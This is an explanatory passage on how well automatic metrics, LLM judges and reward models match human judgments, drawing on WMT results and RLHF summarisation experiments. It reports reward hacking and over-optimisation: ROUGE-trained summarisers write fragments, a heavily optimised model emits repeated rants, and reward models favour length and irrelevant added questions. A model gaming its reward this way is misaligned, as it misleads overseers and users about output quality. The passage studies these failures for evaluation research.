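All of these repairs still take the preference as given, as the theorem does. Suppose that raters who cannot see the source article prefer a fluent summary that reverses the article's finding to an awkward but accurate one 70% of the time. A model that writes the false summaries then has a 70% win rate against one that writes the accurate ones, and both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions still hold.

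A preference predictor adds errors of its own. If p̂ is its predicted preference and p the human one, the error in the win rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,\hat p(y\succ y_0\mid x)-p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\,\big]$$

The average runs over the outputs that the trained model writes, so high accuracy on stored pairs does not guarantee a small error.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* that a reward model's scores can diverge from true performance without any further training. They had three language models answer school mathematics problems, and for each problem kept the one answer out of N that a reward model scored highest. As N grew, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

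## Agreement studies: which scores match human judgments

In an agreement study, researchers collect human judgments of existing outputs and measure how closely a metric's scores match those judgments, without training a model on the metric. They call this meta-evaluation because it evaluates an evaluation method. It can show whether people's preference on a given task rises with word overlap and how often a preference predictor disagrees with people, two questions that theory leaves open.

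Most of the evidence comes from machine translation. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects translations from many systems, gathers new human ratings of them, and invites teams to submit metrics that predict those ratings. The raters usually mark errors or give a score instead of choosing between two outputs, but the scores for two translations of the same text imply a preference.

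### Measures of agreement

At system level, researchers average each system's scores over a test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At segment level, they check whether the metric gives a higher score to the better of two translations of the same segment (a sentence or paragraph). System-level agreement is usually higher because averaging cancels many of the errors on single texts. A developer choosing between two finished models needs system-level agreement. Training depends more on segment-level agreement, because a reward has to separate good outputs from bad ones for the same input.

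The oldest measure is Pearson correlation. With m for a metric's scores of the systems and h for the human scores,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. One very weak system can largely determine its value. Suppose people score four systems at 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric scores them at 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is 0. If we add a fifth system that people score at 40 and the metric scores at 10, the correlation rises to 0.99, although the metric still does not rank the four good systems as people do.

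Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do. In the example, it is 3 out of 6 for the four good systems and 7 out of 10 with the weak one included. Including the weak system still raises the agreement, but much less.

Pairwise accuracy treats every pair as equally certain. If people rate two systems almost the same, the metric gains or loses a full point on what is close to a coin toss. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) uses p-values to correct this. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives the probability of seeing a lead as large as the first system's if the two were equally good. A value near 0 favours the first system, a value near 1 favours the second, and 0.5 favours neither. Researchers run the test once on the human scores and once on the metric's scores, and then compute

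$$\text{SPA}=\frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\big|\,p^{\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Four invented cases show the difference:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.48 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the metric gets the order right but with far too much confidence, so SPA deducts nearly half a point.

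WMT used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration to evaluate metrics at the segment level in 2024 and 2025. This measure compares only translations of the same source text, and counts how often a metric's scores match the human rater's judgment that the first translation is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Many metrics produce decimal scores that almost never match exactly, so the calibration finds a threshold for each metric below which a difference counts as a tie.

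### BLEU in translation up to 2024

Researchers began to question BLEU soon after it became popular. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that a translation's phrases can be rearranged in a huge number of ways without changing its score. It also described an evaluation in which the system that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that outlying systems had inflated many of the reported correlations, as in the five-system example.

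*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 metrics on translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. Each metric's score is the average of its SPA and its segment-level accuracy over the three language pairs. The best metric scored 0.725. BLEU scored 0.589 and came 23rd. The overlap metric chrF, which counts runs of characters instead of words, scored 0.608 and came 20th.

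The organisers included a control that uses only the source text, so it cannot distinguish between translations of the same source. It scored 0.513, which puts BLEU's score only about a third of the way from the control's to the best metric's.

The control also gives a way to read the segment-level results. It assigns the same score to every translation of a segment, which means that it calls every pair a tie, and its accuracy is simply the share of pairs that people rated as equal. Any metric can match this figure if the calibration sets its threshold high enough. BLEU did little more than match it:

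| Segment-level accuracy, 2024 | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only control | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| BLEU | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| chrF | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.436 |
| Best metric | 0.542 | 0.689 | 0.561 |

BLEU's advantage over the control came from ranking whole systems, and it did not hold for every language. BLEU's SPA was about 0.74 for German and Chinese, where the best metrics reached about 0.91. For Spanish, BLEU scored 0.51, below the control's 0.58.

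Most of the leading entries in 2024 were learned metrics, such as xCOMET and MetricX, which are trained on human ratings of earlier translations. They closely resemble reward models, except that they learn from ratings of single outputs rather than pairwise preferences. They had an advantage in this contest because much of their training data came from previous WMT evaluations.

### The reversal of 2025

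A year later, LLM judges had taken the lead at system level. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested metrics on 16 language pairs, 14 of which had reference translations. GPT-4.1, given a simple prompt and no reference, reached a system-level SPA of 0.849 and Claude 4 reached 0.833, compared with 0.789 for chrF and 0.770 for BLEU.

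At segment level the order was reversed. YiSi-1 scored highest at 0.558, followed by chrF (0.554), BERTScore (0.553), BLEU (0.543), GPT-4.1 (0.489) and Claude 4 (0.352). Like BLEU and chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare an output with a reference, but they match words using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning in context, so they give credit for synonyms.

The organisers called the result surprising and offered several possible causes. They had deliberately chosen source texts that were hard to translate. The segments were paragraphs, so each language pair had fewer of them than in the past. The languages and the quality of the translations also varied more widely. The organisers checked whether SPA was responsible for the overlap metrics' strong showing at system level, and ruled this out because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results. They concluded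 that the outcome needs more analysis.

chrF's lead over the prompted LLM judges came partly from its access to the reference, a professional translation that the judges did not have. One entry, TASER, allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same OpenAI model with and without the reference. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.549 with the reference and 0.499 without it.

The segment-level measure may also have lowered the LLM judges' results. Most raters in 2025 gave scores from 0 to 100, which produce far fewer exact ties than counting errors does. The source-only control, which ties every pair, scored 0.193. An LLM judge also creates ties when it gives many translations a round score such as 80 or 85, and calibration can only add ties. chrF rarely gives two different texts the same score. People also rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed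 most, as measured by chrF, and this selection may have favoured chrF.

Learned metrics had a different problem because some teams had tuned their translation systems against automatic metrics, for example by using one as part of the reward. Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level agreement using only systems very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The SPA of COMET-22, a popular learned metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's changed by only 0.001, to 0.769. BLEU had looked clearly better than COMET-22 on the full set, but the two were level on the reduced set.

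This is metric interference, a distortion that occurs when the evaluation metric, or a related one, also shaped the outputs. The organisers warned developers not to compare versions of a system using any metric involved in its training. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were almost unaffected, presumably because few teams had trained against them. The comparison is observational, and removing systems also changes the difficulty of the ranking, but the COMET family benefited so consistently that coincidence seems unlikely.

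Even where BLEU ranks systems fairly well, small differences in BLEU scores are weak evidence that people would rate the systems differently. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points, or 2.8 chrF points, for there to be an 80% chance that people's ratings also differ significantly. Yet a gap of 0.87 BLEU was usually enough for the difference in BLEU itself to be statistically significant. A developer can therefore report a statistically significant one-point gain and still have little reason to think that readers would notice it.

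Good average agreement is also weak evidence that a metric catches rare, severe failures. Some systems produced output in the wrong language, dialect or script. The organisers used F1, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each metric identified translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For English–Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, Claude 4 scored 73%, and chrF scored 17%.

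### LLM judges in 2026

WMT26 (2026) changed the human evaluation so that raters saw three translations side by side. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on the team's own translation models, reproduces the organisers' results for eight language directions. At segment level, the new measure correlates differences in score between translations instead of counting correct verdicts, so a judge no longer loses all credit for a pair by scoring it as a tie.

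LLM judges now led at both levels. The top official entry was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which worked without references and averaged 0.830 over the two levels. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.828 and chrF 0.746. Tencent's judge, TransRubric, which uses the same Gemini model, scored 0.832 in the company's own test, only 0.002 above the official entry.

The table compares a leading LLM judge with other metrics in each year. Numbers are comparable within a column but not between years, because the measures, languages and raters changed.

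| | 2024, both levels | 2025, system | 2025, segment | 2026, system | 2026, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge* | 0.711 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.617 | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| chrF | 0.608 | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |

*GEMBA-ESA in 2024, GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces.

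The 2026 gap between Gemini and chrF is small for whole systems (0.034) and much larger for segments (0.135). This is roughly what we would expect if chrF makes many errors on single texts that mostly cancel out over a test set. For choosing between systems, chrF remains a reasonable check that needs little compute, and in 2026 it again did better than COMET-22.

Language models do not always agree well with human judgments either. An entry built on Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697, below chrF. But in *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that smaller open models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, could agree with people at system level more closely than traditional neural metrics do.

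### When the reference is worse than the output

An overlap metric gives its highest score to a copy of the reference, so it cannot score an output higher for being better than the reference. This limitation mattered little when human translations were clearly better than machine translations.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked up how the human reference ranked when WMT's raters scored it alongside the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023 it came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three pairs. It was second in Japanese–Chinese and eighth in English–Spanish, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth. Over the three years, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

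The 2024 rankings understate the quality of the references. Freitag and colleagues explain that raters of the German and Spanish speech texts checked translations against an automatic transcript that contained errors, while the human translators had worked from correct input. The Spanish reference got an average penalty of 2.42 on speech and no more than 0.20 on any other kind of text. Japanese–Chinese did not have this problem, and its reference came a close second, with a penalty of 1.32 against 1.22 for Claude 3.5. It is safer to conclude that the best systems had caught up with the references and that "first in none" overstates their lead.

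Kim and colleagues then tested how errors in a reference affect scores. They took 705 English segments with human-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged every translation in seven ways. Some changes were superficial, such as typing errors, while others changed the meaning, such as adding or removing a negation or replacing a name. They kept the output fixed, scored it against the clean and the damaged reference, and counted how often the damaged reference gave the higher score. People shown the two references chose the clean one 99.8% of the time and otherwise called a tie.

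chrF gave the damaged reference the higher score at most 6% of the time for six of the seven kinds of damage. For the seventh, swapped names, it did so 98% of the time, compared with 95% for BERTScore, and 27% and 23% for the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX. In a ranking of nine systems, errors in names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

The 98% figure for chrF is odd, however, because replacing a name in the reference should normally remove a few matching characters and slightly lower a correct output's score. The swapped references instead raised the score by 43 points out of 100 on average, far more than a few names could account for. How the researchers constructed these items may be part of the reason, so the 98% is weak evidence about how chrF handles wrong names in ordinary references. The learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX had a different weakness. When the reference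 was in an unrelated language, they gave it the higher score 12% and 14% of the time, respectively, while chrF practically never did.

Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 results to compare five language pairs in which people had ranked the naturally occurring reference above every system with three in which it had placed in the middle. The SPA of BLEU and chrF was about 0.15 lower in the second group. Several LLM judges that never saw a reference had an SPA 0.1 to 0.2 higher in that group. Reference quality cannot have caused the judges' higher SPA, so the two groups must differ in other ways, such as how well the models know the languages. But the second group was evidently easier for many judges, so the drop for BLEU and chrF is harder to attribute to the languages alone.

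The WMT26 organisers announced that any references would be either machine translations corrected by people or machine output selected automatically. A corrected translation keeps much of the original wording, so an overlap metric such as chrF will favour systems whose wording resembles that of the system that produced the draft. This would increase chrF's agreement with human judgments if people also rated that system highly, and reduce it otherwise.

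### Summaries, patents and legal answers

Overlap metrics do worse in summarisation. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found weak or negative correlations between overlap metrics and human judgments of summaries. A negative correlation means that summaries with more overlap tended to get lower ratings, which can happen when the better systems rephrase more. ROUGE scores also match human judgments less closely as the summaries being compared improve.

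*LLM-ReSum* found an exception in patents, and *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German legal questions, found another, reporting a correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and human judgments. In both fields much of the wording is fixed. In German contract law, "Rücktritt" (withdrawal from a contract) and "Kündigung" (termination) are different legal acts, so swapping them is a mistake, but in a news summary "fell sharply" and "dropped steeply" are equally good.

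A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an overlap score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one reflecting whether the content is right and the other reflecting the choice among equally good wordings, and that people care only about the content. If the wording part varies k times as much as the content part (measured by variance), the correlation between overlap and human judgment is

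$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}}$$

The correlation is 0.32 when k is 9. It rises to 0.71 when k is 1, which is about the level in *BenGER*. Fixed terminology lowers k. Adding references also lowers it, because more of the acceptable wordings then earn credit.

A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in human judgments unexplained. It also depends on which answers the study included. If some came from very weak models, almost any sensible score would correlate with quality, as in the five-system example. The result is stronger evidence for using BLEU on similar legal answers with similar references than for using it in general. BLEU can also agree well with human judgments when the wording of answers isn't fixed. Chang and colleagues found that it could match strong reward models in agreeing with people's choices between chatbot answers.

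### How closely preference predictors agree with people

People disagree about single texts, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. The Tencent team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the correct answer. On pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators picked the better one only 54.7% of the time on average. TransRubric picked it 59.9% of the time and beat seven of the ten, even though the correct answers came from the annotators' own scores.

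The LLM judge did better than a typical single annotator but still disagreed with the experts' scores on two pairs in five. The report also stresses the judge's stability. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But the first figure measures variation within one judge, while the second measures variation among ten people. Stability also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a judge with a fixed bias would be very stable too.

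*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) similarly found that, on some tasks, language models agreed with human annotators as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement was low in both cases, and the paper concludes that both human and model annotation need to become more reliable.

The format of the judgment also matters. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated several translations of each text and had language models choose the best. In their tests on WMT25 data, comparing the candidates in pairs worked clearly better than scoring each one separately and taking the highest score. A judge's agreement with people on single scores may therefore understate how useful it would be for choosing between two outputs.

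### Why agreement may not survive optimisation

All of these studies test metrics on outputs that were not selected using those metrics, except for outputs from the tuned systems at WMT25. Once a developer optimises a system for a metric, its outputs change, and the earlier agreement figure no longer applies to them.

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs contain a confident falsehood, that people always rank these outputs last, and that a preference predictor always ranks them first. Suppose also that it agrees with people about everything else. On random pairs of outputs, the predictor is wrong only when exactly one of the two contains the falsehood, so its accuracy is

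$$1-2\times 0.01\times 0.99\approx 98\%$$

An agreement study would call this an excellent predictor. But best-of-N picks a false output whenever at least one is among the candidates, which happens with probability

$$1-0.99^{N}$$

That is 1% for a single output, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. A predictor that made random errors on 10% of pairs would look worse in the study but could easily be safer to optimise. Real predictors are rarely wrong in such an extreme way, but Schweisthal and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems show that this failure also occurs outside invented examples.

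The same calculation applies to overlap metrics. A developer who selects outputs by BLEU will end up with errors that BLEU doesn't penalise, such as a missing "no". BLEU's agreement with human judgments was stable at WMT25 partly because few teams now optimise for it.

Still, agreement can carry some information about results after training. Frick and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. They measured how well reward models matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and how well they separated correct from incorrect answers on tasks with checkable answers. They then trained language models using different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Reward models that had agreed better with the earlier votes tended to produce language models that did better in the new ones.

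This supports using agreement to choose between reward models before an expensive training run. The experiment used one base model and a few reward models, so it does not show how well the relation holds under much heavier optimisation. The new human judgments in its final test came from the same platform as the earlier votes, so the test could not reveal faults in judgment that those users share.

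## Experiments that trained on ROUGE or BLEU and asked people

Training on a metric tests it harder than an agreement study does, because the model learns to produce text that the metric overrates. Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups trained systems to raise ROUGE or BLEU and then asked people whether the text had improved. The systems are small and old by current standards, but these experiments explain why developers began to train on human comparisons.

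### Weak rewards and harmful rewards

A metric can be a weak guide to quality without doing any damage. Suppose that the quality of a model's outputs and their metric scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ. Under best-of-N selection, the expected gain in quality over a random output is then

$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma_q\,c_N$$

Here σ_q is the standard deviation of quality, and c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.3 for N = 64. A correlation of 0.3 gives a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 1.2. Under these assumptions, quality rises more slowly when the correlation is low, but it keeps rising however large N becomes.

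Heavy selection lowers quality only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those with merely high scores, as the confident falsehood was in the earlier best-of-N example. To find such outputs, an experimenter has to optimize for the metric and look at the results.

### BLEU in Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the neural network that Google built to improve on its older phrase-based translation system. The developers first trained it to reproduce reference translations, using 36 million sentence pairs for English–French. They then refined it by reinforcement learning. BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, so they used a similar reward called GLEU, which pools all runs of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall:

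$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right)$$

The training objective also included part of the original supervised objective, and refinement stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved. On new English–French text, the average BLEU of eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set.

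For the human evaluation, the team combined the eight English–French models into one system. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each of 500 examples side by side and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English–French translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
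| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system, and its human rating was 0.59 higher. Reinforcement learning added 0.81 BLEU points, which at the same rate would have raised the rating by about 0.14. Instead, the rating fell by 0.02, a change too small to be meaningful.

Google's researchers suggested three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what raters value. The WMT25 organisers later estimated that two systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points before people's ratings are likely to differ significantly, which makes the second reason plausible. The raters also made mistakes. Google's researchers cite a French translation that scored 6 despite grammatical errors and a changed meaning.

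This experiment found neither benefit nor harm from the extra BLEU. Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data because the result cast doubt on whether training with it improved translations or only their BLEU scores.

### ROUGE as a reward for summaries

A year later, a similar experiment did find harm. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summariser on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 300,000 news articles with reference summaries. They compared a supervised version, a version refined with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and a version refined on a mixture of the supervised and ROUGE-L objectives. Five raters scored each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

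| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins with a fluent sentence but then turns into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58 despite having mostly complete sentences. This is probably because each extra common word might match the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalize unfinished sentences. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

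Raters scored the mixed version above the supervised version on both questions, which complicates the case against ROUGE. The ROUGE reward may have helped once the supervised objective kept the text close to normal language, much as the drift penalty does in later preference training. However, the gains were only about 0.3 points, and the paper gives no error estimates. Raters could also see the reference summary, which may have led them to favour summaries that resembled it. Chang and colleagues' 2025 work on BLEU has since revived the idea that overlap can be a useful reward.

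Another way to limit the damage is to restrict what the reward can change. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning with a ROUGE reward only to train the component that selected sentences from the article. A separate component, trained on references, rewrote them, so the reward had no direct influence on the wording. On 100 articles, raters judged the summaries more relevant and more readable than an earlier system's. The two systems differed in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what the ROUGE reward contributed.

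*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric probably amplifies its flaws. In Paulus and colleagues' results, for example, a developer who chose a version by ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L would have chosen the one that raters liked least.

### Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) kept the reinforcement learning but changed the reward. It started from crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The paper counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two of the five summaries of its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this standard.

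They then trained a reward model on the ratings, using the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which of two summaries of an article had the higher rating. The model's input included the article but no reference summary. Its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings, compared with 0.30 for ROUGE-1, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good met the standard.

Böhm and colleagues also distinguish between what makes a good metric and what makes a good reward. A metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality and for many kinds of text, while a reward can be specific to one task and mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones.

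They trained the 2018 sentence-selecting system once with its original ROUGE reward and once with the learned reward, capping the length of the second version's summaries so that both versions' summaries would be about equally long. The learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3. The version trained with the learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and the version trained with ROUGE did so for 15%.

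The people who gave these final ratings were not the crowd workers who supplied the training data, and they also judged grammar and faithfulness to the article. The improvement was therefore more than a higher score from the reward model. But with only 20 articles and three raters, its size is uncertain.

### A larger experiment with human comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to much larger language models in 2020. As references, they used the short summaries that people often add to their Reddit posts under the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The filtered dataset had 123,169 posts, with references of 24 to 48 tokens.

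The researchers avoided training on CNN/Daily Mail partly because its reference summaries are poor. Their labelers gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7 and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Adjusting for length reduced the second figure to 5.68, still slightly above the references. In 20 cases where labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, the researchers found that 13 references omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Training on ROUGE with these references rewards a system for copying both faults, so part of the trouble in the earlier experiments may have come from the references rather than from counting matching words.

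OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that about 80 contractors did the labeling. They practiced on examples that the researchers had already judged, and the team kept the contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For each comparison, labelers wrote down what they understood from the two summaries before reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. On one shared set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

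The team collected 64,832 comparisons in several rounds. After each round, they trained a new reward model on all the data so far, used it to produce better summaries, and sent some of these to the labelers. The final reward model was therefore trained on summaries from earlier optimised models as well as from ordinary ones. About 8,700 comparisons were between two summaries from the same earlier model trained by reinforcement learning.

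Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. The team used the final reward models to train summarisers with PPO and a drift penalty. Training the larger summariser, which had 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days.

In the main evaluation, labelers compared new summaries from each model with the references. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 70%.

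A win rate above 50% against the references is hard to reach by training on ROUGE, because a copy of the reference gets the top score but would win only half its comparisons. The feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores on Reddit posts than the supervised models, so anyone choosing by ROUGE would have chosen the wrong model.

Labelers also gave the larger feedback model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size. The feedback models kept this advantage on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise. The larger one scored 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.40 of an equally large model trained on news references, although the feedback model's summaries were little more than half as long.

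All of these results are new human judgments, not reward-model scores, but the labelers came from the same pool as those who labeled the training data and worked with the same idea of a good summary.

### How well each metric predicted the labelers' choices

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the summary a labeler picked. Both summaries in each comparison came from the same model at the same sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness), so differences in quality between models could not raise a metric's agreement with labelers. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

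| Agreement with a labeler | 1.3B supervised outputs | 6.7B supervised outputs | 6.7B feedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

On the feedback model's outputs, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences no more often than chance, and less often than choosing the longer summary did. The larger reward model still matched them 62% of the time.

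ROUGE did not decline faster than the other measures, though. Between the 6.7B supervised outputs and the feedback outputs, ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell 7.0 points, the larger reward model's fell 7.4, and agreement between labelers fell 10.4. The better model's summaries were evidently harder to tell apart by any of these measures. ROUGE ended at chance because it started only seven points above it. The reward model's slight lead over a second labeler on the feedback outputs means little, since the labelers' figure has a standard error of 5.9 points.

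The reward model also had the advantage of being trained on judgments by the same pool of labelers. But it had learnt more than superficial features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. An overlap metric that counts single words would give both versions nearly the same score, because the swap leaves almost all the words in place.

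### Selecting summaries by ROUGE or by a reward model

To compare the metrics under optimisation, the team used best-of-N selection on up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3B supervised model, and had labelers compare each metric's choice with the reference. This method needs no training, and only the order of the scores matters, so metrics with different scales can compete on equal terms. The divergence between the selected outputs and the starting model also has a simple formula:

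$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

It gives 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 6.6 for N = 2,048.

Labelers' preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than their preference for summaries selected by the reward models, and then fell much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it had access to the reference summary for each post and the reward models did not.

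### Over-optimisation and length

The reward models could fail in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an earlier 1.3B reward model, weakening the drift penalty to allow more optimisation, and had labelers compare the summaries with the references. As optimisation increased, the summaries improved and then got worse, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were opposite to the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later studied this effect systematically in their work on scaling laws.

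The most heavily optimised model had a divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the final 1.3B and 6.7B models. Its summaries still conveyed the rough subject of each post, but nearly all were the same misspelt rant, often ending in "pls halp". OpenAI reports that the best summaries in these tests had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of references, which suggests that the reward model was reliable up to roughly the quality of the best writing in its training data.

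Human comparisons showed when to stop optimising, which the reward model's own scores could not. Both ROUGE and the reward model could be exploited, but optimising for the reward model could go further, and improve the summaries more, before they started to get worse.

Length was a less obvious problem. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learnt to write close to the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In a simple form, it is

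$$\operatorname{logit}\,P(A\succ B)=s_A-s_B+\gamma\log\frac{\text{length of }A}{\text{length of }B}$$

Each s measures how strongly labelers favour a model after accounting for length, and γ measures the effect of length. If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero. This adjustment lowered the 6.7B feedback model's win rate against the references from 70% to 65%. Differences in length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

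The length effect is only partly bias, because a longer summary can include more of the post, and coverage of important information was closely related to labelers' overall scores. But the reward model gave length more weight than people did. The team had people improve existing summaries with small edits and then asked other people to compare the versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher about 65% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%.

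Many Reddit posts in the data ask for advice, and the smaller reward model often scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question made no sense. It scored the version with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time, while the larger reward model scored the original higher about three-quarters of the time.

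### What the OpenAI experiment left open

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the first open reproduction of the earlier result's scaling behaviour on the same task, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Quality again rose with model size, and the 2.8-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

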